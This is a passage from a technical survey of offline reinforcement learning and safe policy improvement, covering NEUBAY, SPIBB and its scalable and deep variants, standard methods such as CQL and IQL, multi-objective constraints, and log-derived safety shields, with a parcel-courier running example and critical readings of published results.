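Longer rollouts reduce the influence of the value estimated for the last simulated state. After H steps, this value has a weight of γ^H in the estimate for the first state. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500.

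NEUBAY, the algorithm in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, relies on this effect. It has no uncertainty penalty and no fixed rollout length. A rollout ends when the episode does, or when the networks' predictions differ more than they do on any logged state-action pair. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. NEUBAY keeps long rollouts realistic by using 100 networks and normalising their activations, which stops the predicted states from growing out of control.

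It also has a different objective. Robust methods maximise the return in the worst plausible model, while NEUBAY maximises the average return over the ensemble:

max over π of { average over M of ρ(π, M) }

This is a *Bayesian* approach in which the ensemble represents a probability distribution over environments. Each rollout uses one network throughout, and the policy has memory, so it can learn to recognise which environment it is in and adapt.

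For example, a program makes 100 choices between two options. The first gives a reward half the time, and the second never appears in the log. With a strong enough penalty, the cautious policy always chooses the first. The Bayesian policy briefly tries the second and keeps choosing it if it gives more reward. It does slightly worse than the cautious policy when the second option is bad and much better when it is good.

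The table compares NEUBAY with the best competing model-based method on each benchmark. All of these competitors use some form of pessimism.

| Benchmark | Number of logs | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL, running robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL, robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| D4RL, ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

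NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 logs, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It did best on low-quality logs and on medium-quality logs with fairly broad coverage. Dropping pessimism is therefore a serious option for some logs, but these results do not show that it is better in general.

Long rollouts were essential to these results. When rollouts were cut off at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, rather than at the maximum, the average score on the D4RL running robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and estimated values rose far above actual performance. Using 5 networks instead of 100 lowered the average to 65.9.

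Small uncertainty penalties left the average score almost unchanged, and the strongest lowered it to 57.4. But on one log from a half-trained Hopper policy, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty weight varied between tasks. The main scores also depend on two settings that were tuned for each log in the true environment, and a company with only logged data cannot tune them this way.

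Bayesian averaging also conflicts with the definition of safe policy improvement. Suppose two models are equally plausible, and a new policy beats the baseline by 0.3 in one and falls short by 0.2 in the other. The average gain is 0.05, so the Bayesian objective favours the new policy, while relative pessimism keeps the baseline. Trying an unfamiliar action to learn about it may be acceptable when handling parcels but not when treating patients. For safety-critical uses, the NEUBAY paper itself suggests bringing penalties back.

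### Detecting model exploitation

A company can check whether a policy is exploiting the model's errors without running it in the real environment. The simplest measure is the ensemble's disagreement on simulated state-action pairs, divided by its average disagreement on the logged data. If this ratio keeps rising during training, the policy is moving into regions where the model has little data. Some of the disagreement comes from rollout length alone, so the ratio can be compared with the same ratio for rollouts of the baseline policy.

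Low disagreement does not prove that the model is right, because all the networks learn from the same log. If couriers call only when they see a light on and nobody records the lights, every network will overestimate the success of evening calls by about the same amount.

Predicted returns can also reveal errors. In the courier problem, no value can exceed 1, so an estimate of 1.5 must be wrong. More generally, no value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ). A prediction within that bound but above the best logged return is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove an error, since MOPO's jumping policy earned more than twice the best logged return.

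If the simulated rewards are higher than any in the log, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the model. If the rewards look normal but the Q values keep growing, the edge-of-reach problem is more likely. In that case, longer rollouts or taking the lowest of several Q estimates may help more than a better model.

The company can also hold back some trajectories and train a second ensemble on them. If the finished policy earns much less in the second ensemble than in the first, it probably relies on errors specific to the first. The same trajectories can help the company choose the rollout length. The company starts the model from a held-back state, feeds it the recorded actions, and compares the predicted states with the recorded ones after 5, 20 and 50 steps. This tests the model only on the baseline's behaviour, so the errors under a new policy are likely to be larger.

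Yu and colleagues propose choosing COMBO's β and f without a simulator by trying a few settings and keeping the one with the lowest average Q on simulated pairs relative to logged pairs. This guards against overestimated values, but it may select a more cautious policy than necessary, because a setting that finds a real improvement outside the log can also raise Q on simulated pairs.

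## Scaling up: tree search and deep Q-learning with the constraint

SPIBB stores a value for every state and updates all of them in each round. That works if the courier company plans for one parcel at a time, but the state may have to describe ten parcels in a van. With 5 kinds of address and 3 possible counts of failed attempts per parcel, and 4 times of day, there are over two trillion states. Tree search avoids this problem by planning only for states that come up, and neural networks avoid it by sharing values between similar states. SPIBB's constraint can be used with both, but only part of its proof still applies.

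### Planning only for the current state

Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, apply the constraint inside Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state before choosing one action. Their algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, uses the estimated model as its simulator. For each decision it works as follows:

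1. Start a simulation at the current state, and build a tree of the states it reaches.
2. In each simulated state, add up the baseline's probabilities for the bootstrapped actions. With that total probability, draw one of these actions in the baseline's proportions.
3. Otherwise, take the well-sampled action with the highest Q(s, a) + 2C·√(ln n(s) / n(s, a)). Here n counts simulated visits, not log records, and the constant C sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely simulated.
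4. Beyond the edge of the tree, treat bootstrapped actions as before and choose among the others at random.
5. After m simulations, copy the baseline's probabilities for the bootstrapped actions at the current state, give the rest to the well-sampled action with the highest average return, and draw the real action.

In the four-action state used earlier, 10% of simulated visits go to action 1 and 20% to action 4. The search determines the split of the other 70% between actions 2 and 3.

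Castellini and colleagues prove that the result approaches SPIBB's policy as the number of simulations, m, grows. Ignoring constants, their bound on the error in the state's value contains the term (LK)^D / m, where L and K are the numbers of rare and well-sampled actions per state and D is the tree's depth. With two actions of each kind and a depth of 10, this term is about a million divided by m. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative for the 100 to 10,000 simulations in most of their experiments.

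The constraint holds for any m, because step 5 copies the baseline exactly. Too few simulations can only lead to a wrong choice among well-sampled actions. The estimation-error term in SPIBB's ζ still applies, but the gain in the estimated model may now be negative, which it never is under SPIBB.

### What tree search can and cannot scale

The main test was SysAdmin, in which a program maintains a ring of computers. Each machine either works or has failed, so N machines give 2^N states. A failure makes neighbouring machines more likely to fail. At each step the program can reboot one machine or do nothing, which gives N + 1 actions.

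On a laptop, SPIBB could handle up to 10 machines, or 1,024 states, and a version that solves the Bellman equation by repeated updates could handle 12 machines. MCTS-SPIBB handled 35 machines, or 34 billion states, in about 12 seconds per decision with 4,000 simulations. Its average return over 20 runs was higher than the baseline's with 13, 20 and 35 machines.

The times are not directly comparable, since SPIBB computes the whole policy while MCTS-SPIBB computes a single decision. Storage may also explain part of SPIBB's limit. A full table of transition probabilities for 13 machines has 940 million entries and takes about 7.5 gigabytes, and the laptop had 10 gigabytes.

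Tree search does not reduce the need for data. With 5,000 trajectories and a threshold of 5, the share of well-sampled actions fell from 98% with 4 machines to 4% with 35. In the larger network, which has 36 actions, that is about 1.4 well-sampled actions per state, and SPIBB needs at least two to change the policy in a state. Castellini and colleagues attribute the smaller improvements in large networks to this shortage.

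The performance guarantee is also uninformative at this size. With 34 billion states and a threshold of 5, the first term of the 2019 bound is about 390,000·V_max / (1 − γ), although no loss can exceed 2·V_max. The two-successor bound reduces this term to about 20·V_max / (1 − γ) with δ = 0.1, which is still above that maximum.

In separate safety tests on the gridworld and on SysAdmin with 7 machines, MCTS-SPIBB and SPIBB performed almost identically and never fell below the baseline, while basic RL fell below it on the smallest logs. But each setting used only 20 logs, so a failure that affects one log in a hundred would have only an 18% chance of appearing. MCTS-SPIBB again performed much like SPIBB in 10,000 runs on Wet Chicken, which is stronger evidence.

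*Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) adds SDP-SPIBB (scalable dynamic programming), a variant that keeps policy iteration, and reports that both algorithms scale much better than SPIBB across four benchmarks. Ordinary SPIBB loops over all pairs of states and all pairs of actions, while SDP-SPIBB updates only well-sampled state-action pairs (Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli, *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems*). The amount of computation it needs therefore depends on the size of the log instead of the number of possible states, and grows as a company adds records. An implementation should still evaluate rare actions that have some records, because the policy continues to take them at the baseline's rate and their outcomes affect the values of earlier states.

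### Several agents at once

If ten vans choose among four options each, there are about a million joint actions, and hardly any of them will reach a count threshold. Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*, apply the factored counts described earlier to each agent's own actions. If the outcome for one van depends only on its own action and its neighbour's, the log must contain enough records of those two actions together, whatever the other eight vans did. A joint action counts as well sampled only if every such part reaches its threshold.

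FV-MCTS-SPIBB first draws a joint action from the baseline. If any part of that action has too few records, the agents carry it out. Otherwise, the algorithm replaces it with the best well-sampled joint action it can find. Drawing an action first avoids adding up baseline probabilities across a million options.

To find the replacement, the algorithm splits the value of a joint action into parts:

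Q(a) = Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum runs over agents and the second over pairs that need to coordinate. Variable elimination finds the exact maximum but can take exponential time when many agents are linked. Max-Plus, a faster solver, passes messages between neighbours about the best value each choice allows. It is guaranteed to find the maximum only if the links contain no cycle, so the guarantee does not cover a ring of machines. Convergence to SPIBB's policy also requires that the value can be split into these two sums. This may not be possible even when each outcome depends only on neighbours, because a failed machine can eventually affect the whole network.

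In a multi-agent version of SysAdmin with 8 agents, both solvers reached a return of about 22, compared with 15 for MCTS-SPIBB and SDP-SPIBB and 13 for the baseline. Variable elimination became too slow at 16 agents. With 24 and 32 agents, only the Max-Plus version improved on the baseline. The 32-agent problem has about 10^30 joint states and 4 billion joint actions.

### Pseudo-counts and SPIBB-DQN

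With continuous states, nearly every count is 0 or 1, and exact SPIBB returns the baseline. Laroche and colleagues therefore use pseudo-counts, which they define as

Ñ(s, a) = Σ max(0, 1 − distance(s, sᵢ))

where the sum runs over the log records in which the action was also a. Records at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 add 0.8, 0.5 and 0, for a pseudo-count of 1.3.

The pseudo-count depends on the distance measure. If two evening calls differ only in that one was at 18:00 and the other at 18:30, the second adds 0.5 to the first one's pseudo-count when the company measures time in hours, and nothing when it measures time in minutes. The distance also has to reflect what matters for the outcome, since two addresses 50 metres apart may be a shop and a private house.

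SPIBB-DQN uses these pseudo-counts to decide which actions are rare, then trains a neural network on SPIBB's model-free target. With a threshold of 0, it is identical to DQN (deep Q-network), the standard algorithm for learning Q values with a neural network.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB-DQN on a simulated helicopter that starts at a random position and speed. Its nine actions combine backward, zero or forward thrust along each of two axes. An episode ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter flies too fast, and otherwise with a reward that depends on where it leaves the area. The baseline was a partly trained DQN policy with some randomness added.

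Laroche and colleagues made 300 runs, with logs of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions. Ordinary DQN did worse than the baseline on average, and its 10%-CVaR, the mean of the worst 30 runs, was the lowest possible. SPIBB-DQN had a higher mean than the baseline with thresholds of 1 or more, and a higher 10%-CVaR with thresholds of 8 or more. They also tried RaMDP with penalty factors from 0.001 to 0.1, without success.

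A further test used logs of 10,000 transitions and varied the noise in the helicopter's movement. The baseline flew better with less noise and was harder to improve. SPIBB-DQN still improved on it safely under more noise, at thresholds of 5 and 10. These results come from one simulated task in which straight-line distance between states is a sensible measure of similarity, so a threshold of 8 has no special meaning in other tasks.

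### Deep-SPIBB: learned uncertainty

Straight-line distance is nearly useless for images, because shifting a picture by a few pixels changes most of its values. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train networks to estimate uncertainty. Their algorithm, deep-SPIBB, keeps Soft-SPIBB's budget but replaces the count-based margin with

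û(s, a) = û(s) / √β̂(a | s)

where β̂ is an estimate of the baseline and û(s) measures how unfamiliar the state is. The formula imitates counting. If a state has 400 visits and couriers choose an action 4% of the time, there are 16 records of that action. With û(s) = 1/√400, the formula gives 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which is exactly 1/√16.

To estimate û(s), the method trains several networks to reproduce the output of a fixed random network from noisy examples at the logged states. The noise averages out in familiar states, so each trained network's output nearly matches the fixed network's there, but the outputs differ in unfamiliar states. If each state had its own table entry, this error would shrink in proportion to 1/√N(s), as a count-based margin does, but that rate isn't guaranteed with neural networks.

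Deep-SPIBB can also use two budgets. The training budget ε_train limits the policy whose values the Q network learns, while the evaluation budget ε_eval limits the policy that the company deploys. If ε_eval is 0, the deployed policy is the estimated baseline. If both budgets are unlimited, the method becomes plain offline RL.

A value penalty has no setting that recovers the baseline policy. As its weight grows, rewards stop affecting the policy, which instead favours whatever has the lowest estimated uncertainty. If the network wrongly assigns low uncertainty to a state, a heavier penalty pushes the policy further towards that state. Tightening deep-SPIBB's budget, by contrast, moves the policy back towards the baseline, however poor the uncertainty estimates are.

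Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on two small games, with five kinds of log and ten logs of each kind. In Cartpole the program balances a pole, and in Catch it catches a falling object shown as a simple image. Deep-SPIBB with separately tuned budgets beat the value penalty on all ten combinations of game and kind of log, although both used the same uncertainty estimates. Compared with BCQ and CQL, two methods without explicit uncertainty estimates, it did much better in Cartpole and about as well in Catch.

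On Atari games, with 1% of a standard dataset, it scored two to four times as high as a policy trained to imitate the log. The value penalty never scored as high as imitation. Deep-SPIBB did slightly better than BCQ and about as well as CQL.

The Atari results come from three runs per game, and the uncertainty estimates may contribute little to them. On Seaquest, û(s, a) = 1/√β̂(a | s), which ignores how familiar the state is, beat an estimator trained on states and actions together. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that state uncertainty either matters little in that game or is too hard to estimate. If it matters little, limiting the policy's distance from the baseline would work nearly as well.

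The budget is a sum over actions, so the method needs a finite set of actions. The paper that introduced the method left open how to extend it to continuous actions such as steering angles.

### Four standard methods and how they work

BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL are common choices for problems of this size. None of them uses record counts.

**BCQ** (batch-constrained Q-learning) excludes actions that the baseline rarely takes. In the discrete-action version, an action is available if its estimated baseline probability is at least τ times that of the most common action, and the policy always takes the available action with the highest Q. In the four-action state, action 1 has a baseline probability of 0.1 and the most common action has 0.4, for a ratio of 0.25. With τ = 0.3, BCQ excludes action 1 and always takes action 3. With τ = 0.2, it always takes action 1, even though that action's high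 value comes from two records, because the rule doesn't depend on the number of records.

**CQL** (conservative Q-learning), on which COMBO builds, lowers values instead. To the usual squared error it adds

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action) ]

where the sum runs over all actions. Minimising this term pushes down high values and raises the value of the action in the log. In the idealised version, it acts like a penalty of α · (π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1). Always taking action 1 then costs 9α and always taking action 3 costs 2.3α. With α = 0.05 their penalised values are 0.45 and 0.48, so action 3 is better, but with α = 0.01 action 1 comes out ahead. Again the number of records has no effect.

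**TD3+BC** is for continuous actions. TD3 is an online algorithm that trains two Q networks and uses the lower estimate in its targets. "BC" stands for behaviour cloning, which means imitating the log. The policy μ minimises

−α · Q(s, μ(s)) / C + ‖μ(s) − a‖² / n

where a is the logged action, n is the number of action dimensions and C keeps Q on a standard scale. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, show that for a fixed Q this amounts to staying close to the *average* logged action. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight into it.

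**IQL** (implicit Q-learning) learns its values only from actions in the log. It fits the state value V with more weight on errors where V is too low. Suppose two equally common actions are worth 0.2 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.9 on errors where V is too low and 0.1 where it is too high, V becomes 0.74 rather than the average, 0.5. V thus approaches the value of the best logged action without IQL evaluating any unlogged ones. IQL then trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each by exp(h · (Q − V)). With h = 3, this raises the better action's probability from 50% to 86%. Avoiding unlogged actions doesn't remove sampling error, so an evening call that succeeded twice by luck still gets a high value and extra weight.

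### Combining them with a count-based constraint

SPIBB's proof requires accurate estimates of what follows each well-sampled action, exact copying of the baseline for rare actions, and a final policy at least as good as the baseline in the estimated model. The combinations with tree search and deep Q-learning fail to meet different requirements.

| Added to SPIBB's constraint | What the proof loses |
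|---|---|
| Tree search | With finitely many simulations, the final policy may be worse than the baseline in the estimated model |
| Q network, including one trained by CQL or IQL, with exact counts | The same, because the network may rank actions differently from the estimated model |
| Pseudo-counts | Accurate estimates, because the records come from other states with different outcomes |
| Estimated baseline | Exact copying, at the price of the extra loss that Simão and colleagues derived |
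| BCQ's filter on all actions | Exact copying, because the policy drops rare actions |
| IQL's weighted imitation | Exact copying, because the weights also change the probabilities of rare actions |
| TD3+BC | Accurate estimates, because continuous actions have no exact counts, and exact copying, because a deterministic policy cannot reproduce a random baseline |

A company that wants to use CQL or IQL with discrete actions should therefore apply the constraint last. The network ranks the well-sampled actions, and the final policy copies the baseline on all other actions. The estimation-error term of ζ then still holds if the counts are exact and the baseline is known. If the states fit in a table, the company can also check that the final policy beats the baseline in the estimated model. BCQ's filter doesn't affect this argument if it only narrows the choice among well-sampled actions.

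Pseudo-counts are a more serious problem, because collecting more records may not remove the error they introduce. If private houses and shops count as similar, thousands of shop records still won't show the success rate at houses. A proof would need to assume that outcomes in similar states differ by at most a specified amount.

Deep-SPIBB has weaker theoretical support, since Soft-SPIBB itself has not been proved safe. It comes closest to being covered by a theorem when ε_train = 0. The Q network then estimates the baseline's values, and the final policy is advantageous according to those estimates, as the repaired theorem of Scholl and colleagues requires. But that theorem uses averages of independent logged returns and margins based on counts, and deep-SPIBB replaces both with network outputs.

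*Deep SPI* (2025) derives safe-improvement guarantees from the accuracy of a learned model and the quality of its state representation. These guarantees are for online learning, where new data keep arriving, so they do not cover learning from a fixed log.

### One improvement step or many

With ε_train = 0, deep-SPIBB becomes *one-step* reinforcement learning. It learns the value of each action under the baseline, then improves the policy once. The value estimates never depend on what a new policy would do later, so errors cannot build up over repeated rounds of improvement.

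Stopping early can miss improvements that depend on each other. Suppose leaving a parcel next door at midday is worth 0.5. Couriers who keep it in the van achieve 0.4 in the evening, although the best evening action is worth 0.6. With γ = 0.9, keeping the parcel is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in the first round, so the improved policy leaves it next door. The second round accounts for the better evening action, so keeping the parcel is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the policy keeps it.

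Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that an ε_train much smaller than ε_eval often worked best, especially in harder games. The best ε_eval changed little with ε_train, so a user can tune them one after the other. In Nadjahi and colleagues' random problems, however, stopping after one round of improvement limited performance on large logs. The two findings are consistent if repeated improvement helps only where value estimates are reliable.

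Choi and colleagues train a chain of policies on the same Q network. The first stays close to the logged actions, and each later one stays close to the policy before it. A total step size T, divided equally among the policies, controls how strongly the chain follows Q. A chain of one policy is TD3+BC with α = 2T. The table shows average D4RL scores over nine logs from three simulated robots, with four training runs per setting.

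| Total step size T | One policy (TD3+BC) | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

The length of the chain hardly matters with small steps. With larger steps, a chain of four does much better, and a poor choice of T does less harm. This would help a company that can't tune T in a simulator, but even the chain of four fell to 41.4 at the largest values.

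The reason for the gain is less clear. When Choi and colleagues anchored the later policies to the first one instead of to their predecessors, the average score barely changed, though scores rose on some logs and fell on others. Only the first policy in the chain supplies the targets for training Q, and in a chain of four it takes a quarter of the total step, so the final policy can move further from the log without affecting those targets. This is the same arrangement as a small ε_train with a larger ε_eval. It may explain much of the gain, although Choi and colleagues did not show that the Q network became more accurate.

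Longer chains were not always better. With IQL's values and weighted imitation, they helped on one mixed-quality Hopper log at intermediate step sizes. On expert data from Hopper and HalfCheetah, a single policy did well at T = 1.5, while the performance of longer chains collapsed. Choosing T on two robots and applying it to the third also gave mixed results.

These comparisons do not produce a single ranking of the methods. Deep-SPIBB performed best in Cartpole, where uncertainty is easy to estimate, but only matched CQL on Atari. For continuous control, IQL scored higher than CQL in the D4RL averages that Bhardwaj and colleagues collected, and ATAC scored higher than both. Average scores are also a poor measure of the risk from an unlucky log. A company with discrete actions could start with a training budget of zero and a small evaluation budget, and allow repeated improvement only in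 states where the log has many records.

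## Adding safety limits that the baseline itself may break

All the guarantees so far compare the new policy's return with the baseline's, so they don't limit harm that the reward leaves out or that the baseline already causes. Suppose couriers leave a parcel on an open porch in 2% of visits to some state. A dataset with 100 visits to that state has only about two records of this action, too few for SPIBB to change its probability, so the new policy keeps the baseline's 2%. It then leaves at least one parcel on a porch in about a third of rounds with 20 such stops.

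Subtracting damage from the reward helps, but extra deliveries can still outweigh extra damage. Suppose the baseline delivers 60% of parcels and damages 5%, while a new policy delivers 75% and damages 12%. With equal weights, the score rises from 0.55 to 0.63, so the new policy counts as an improvement even though damage has more than doubled.

### Keeping every signal at the baseline's level

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, therefore keep the signals separate. A cost counts as a negative reward, and the new policy must satisfy

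Probability[ ρ_k(π) ≥ ρ_k(π_b) − ζ for every signal k ] ≥ 1 − δ

Among the policies that meet this condition, the method looks for the one with the highest weighted sum of returns, using weights λ_k that the user chooses. With badly chosen weights, it may miss a possible improvement, but it can't make any signal much worse than under the baseline.

S-OPT, the version based on SPIBB, keeps Soft-SPIBB's deviation budget. It also takes the condition from Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB that the new policy must be advantageous, and applies it to each signal separately. The table shows the effect of this condition in one state, assuming every action has enough records that the deviation budget does not restrict the policy.

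| | Neighbour | Porch | Hold | Delivered | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of delivery | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Chance of damage | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | – | – |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.025 |
| Weighted sum only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| S-OPT | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.025 |

With equal weights, the porch has the highest score, so maximizing the weighted sum alone sends every parcel there and quadruples the damage. S-OPT gains less but doesn't increase the damage.

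Satija and colleagues state that S-OPT loses at most ε · V_max / (1 − γ) on any signal, with probability at least 1 − δ. They take this bound from the Soft-SPIBB theorem, whose proof Scholl and colleagues later had to repair. S-OPT computes its action values in the estimated model, so the gap in that proof also affects its guarantee. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99, as in Satija and colleagues' experiments, a budget of ε = 0.01 allows a loss of V_max.

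H-OPT, the other version, extends HCPI, which tests mixtures of a trained policy and the baseline by importance sampling (reweighting logged returns). H-OPT tries ten mixtures, and a mixture passes if, for every signal, the lower bound on its return is at least the baseline's average logged return. Each of the d signals gets a failure probability of δ/d, so the total is at most δ by the union bound. If no mixture passes, H-OPT returns the baseline. The proof covers only a single candidate, and testing ten on the same data makes it more likely that one worse than the baseline passes by chance. In the experiments, H-OPT used a t-test, which is only approximate, because a rigorous bound turned out to be very conservative.

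### The grid and sepsis experiments

Satija and colleagues tested both versions on 100 random 10×10 grids in which each cell had a 30% chance of being a pit. The first signal rewarded reaching the goal quickly, and the second gave a penalty of 1 for every action taken in a pit. The logs contained 10 to 2,000 trajectories, and a run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either signal.

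Optimising the weighted sum alone failed often at every log size. Adding the condition on each signal without a deviation budget fixed this only on large logs. S-OPT and H-OPT generally kept the failure rate below the 10% target, although S-OPT failed more often with ε = 1 than with ε = 0.1. After tuning on a single grid, S-OPT improved more than H-OPT on logs of the same size.

In theory, extra signals hardly widen the error margins. In a test on 10 grids, however, both methods became so cautious with more than 17 signals that returning the baseline was the best choice. This may be because each extra signal adds a condition in every state.

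The second experiment used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Satija and colleagues grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses of two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), into 25 actions. One signal was +100 at the end of a stay if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The other was a penalty of 10 for each treatment that appeared fewer than 10 times in the training data for that state. This penalty reflects how rare a treatment is in the data, which may not indicate whether it is harmful.

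Each cell gives the estimated survival return, then the rare-treatment cost. The clinicians' own policy scored 64.78 / 13.58.

| Method | Weight on survival only | Equal weights | Weight on rare treatments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum only | 97.68 / 27.64 | 87.17 / 2.41 | 58.27 / 0.04 |
| Condition on each signal, no budget | 91.62 / 15.18 | 86.77 / 2.53 | 76.05 / 0.07 |
| S-OPT | 66.11 / 13.42 | 86.77 / 2.53 | 76.07 / 0.07 |
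| H-OPT | 65.95 / 13.37 | 86.37 / 2.58 | 76.54 / 0.09 |

Only S-OPT and H-OPT did at least as well as the clinicians on both signals for every choice of weights. But H-OPT probably returned the clinicians' policy unchanged when only survival counted, because its score of 65.95 matches the estimate that the paper gives elsewhere for the clinicians on a test set. With equal weights, S-OPT scored the same as the version without a deviation budget. The S-OPT experiment fixed δ at 1 and tuned only ε, so no proved bound applies.

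The survival estimates are hard to believe. Survivors stayed 57 hours on average and each step covers four hours, so discounting reduces their +100 reward to about 87. A score of 86.77 would therefore mean that almost every patient survived, and a score of 97.68 would also require patients to leave within about ten hours. Satija and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence that the policies are ready for use.

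The recommended treatments can be compared without relying on these estimates. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. The policy trained on survival alone recommended them in 562 of those states, including 295 at a high dose. S-OPT with equal weights recommended them in 93, including 47 at a high dose. S-OPT was therefore much less aggressive, although this doesn't show that it was better for patients.

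### Computing a shield from the log

S-OPT only prevents costs from rising, so if the baseline damages 5% of parcels, the new policy may do so too. A *shield* instead removes actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state, even if the baseline takes them. Earlier work on shields assumed a known model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. Galesloot and colleagues compute the shield from the log. The user must specify the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The method then works as follows:

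1. Estimate the probability of every possible transition, and put an interval around it with half-width √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ), where N is the state-action count and δ_T is the failure probability for one transition.
2. For every action, compute the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first, using the worst probabilities within the intervals and assuming the safest possible actions afterwards.
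3. Remove every action for which this chance is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.
4. Remove the same actions from the baseline, and run SPIBB with the actions that remain.

With N = 100 and δ_T = 0.001, the half-width is √(7.60/200), or about 0.195. Suppose that in 100 records of leaving a parcel with a neighbour, 90 parcels were delivered and 10 were lost. The worst-case probability of delivery is then 0.705, and a shield with θ = 0.2 removes the action. With the same percentages in 1,000 records, the half-width falls to 0.062 and the worst case rises to 0.838, so the shield keeps the action.

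Even if no parcel was ever lost this way, the shield would need 96 records before allowing the action. If the user declares loss impossible, the shield allows it without any records. The list of possible transitions is therefore critical to safety, because a missing entry can make a dangerous action look safe.

Step 2 uses the kind of update described earlier for robust decision processes. Target states have value 1, unsafe states have value 0, and every other state has the value of its safest action. If δ_T is δ_I divided by the number of possible transitions, then by the union bound all intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ_I.

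However, Galesloot and colleagues shift each estimate slightly towards equal probabilities, while the half-width formula applies to the unshifted frequency, so the stated confidence may not hold exactly on small logs.

### What the shield does not limit

The risk θ applies to one action followed by the safest possible behaviour. The shield doesn't count the risks that the policy has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable but weakens the guarantee. Suppose a route has ten states, each with a harmless action and one that has a 15% chance of ending in an unsafe state. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the risky action in every state, because a safe continuation always exists. A policy that takes it every time reaches the target with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, so its total risk is about 80%. Galesloot and colleagues still call such a policy "θ-safe" because it uses only allowed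 actions.

The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one allowed action. If a state has none, the implementation keeps the safest action and any others whose worst-case chance is within a margin κ of that action's. The guarantee no longer covers such states.

When the shield removes an action that the baseline takes, the method divides that action's probability equally among the remaining actions. In the four-action state used earlier, the baseline probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing action 4 changes the other three to 0.167, 0.467 and 0.367. SPIBB then copies 0.167 for action 1, which has only two records, and gives the remaining 0.833 to action 3. As a result, the policy takes action 1 more often than the couriers did, despite the lack of data on it.

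This *shielded baseline* also didn't produce the log. SPIBB's proof requires a log from the policy whose probabilities it copies for rare actions, so its performance guarantee doesn't automatically hold when the shield changes those probabilities. Galesloot and colleagues describe the result as an approximate improvement over the shielded baseline, but don't prove a theorem that covers both performance and safety.

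### Results on four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and DUIPI with and without the shield in 1,000-run experiments on four problems: Frozen Lake, random problems with added trap states, Wet Chicken, and a Pacman game with 117,649 states in which the player must reach a goal without meeting either of two ghosts. They set θ to 0.01 in Pacman and 0.2 elsewhere.

The shielded versions generally did better on small logs, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, and about equally well on large ones. In Pacman, the average return of the worst ten shielded runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs at every log size. In Frozen Lake, the shielded policies trained on small logs didn't reach the goal, but they almost never had negative returns. In the random problems, many actions carry some risk of a trap, and the shielded policies had returns slightly below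 zero with the smallest logs.

These results probably depend heavily on the rule for states without an allowed action. With δ_T = 0.001 and θ = 0.01, a shield would need about 38,000 records of an action that could fail before allowing it, even if none of them showed a failure. Few actions in a game of Pacman's size can have that many records, so the shield there must often have kept the safest available actions instead of enforcing the threshold.

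The evidence on safety is also indirect. A negative return shows that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, because only those states give negative rewards. But a policy with a positive return may enter them too, if it reaches the goal often enough to outweigh the failures. Counting visits to unsafe states would have measured safety directly.

More data sometimes made the shielded baseline worse, because as the intervals narrow, the worst-case estimates improve and more of the baseline's risky actions meet a fixed threshold. A company that retrains on a growing log should therefore review the threshold θ each time. But a threshold that is too strict can exclude an action with a high reward and a small risk.

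### Selecting whole trajectories

A shield requires a list of unsafe states, which may be hard to write down. A supervisor at the courier company may still be able to judge which of two short stretches of a delivery round looks safer. Haroon and Fleming (*Certified Safety Curation*, 2026) train a network on such comparisons to give every state a safety score. They then rank whole trajectories by average score, keep the best ones and train a policy to imitate them.

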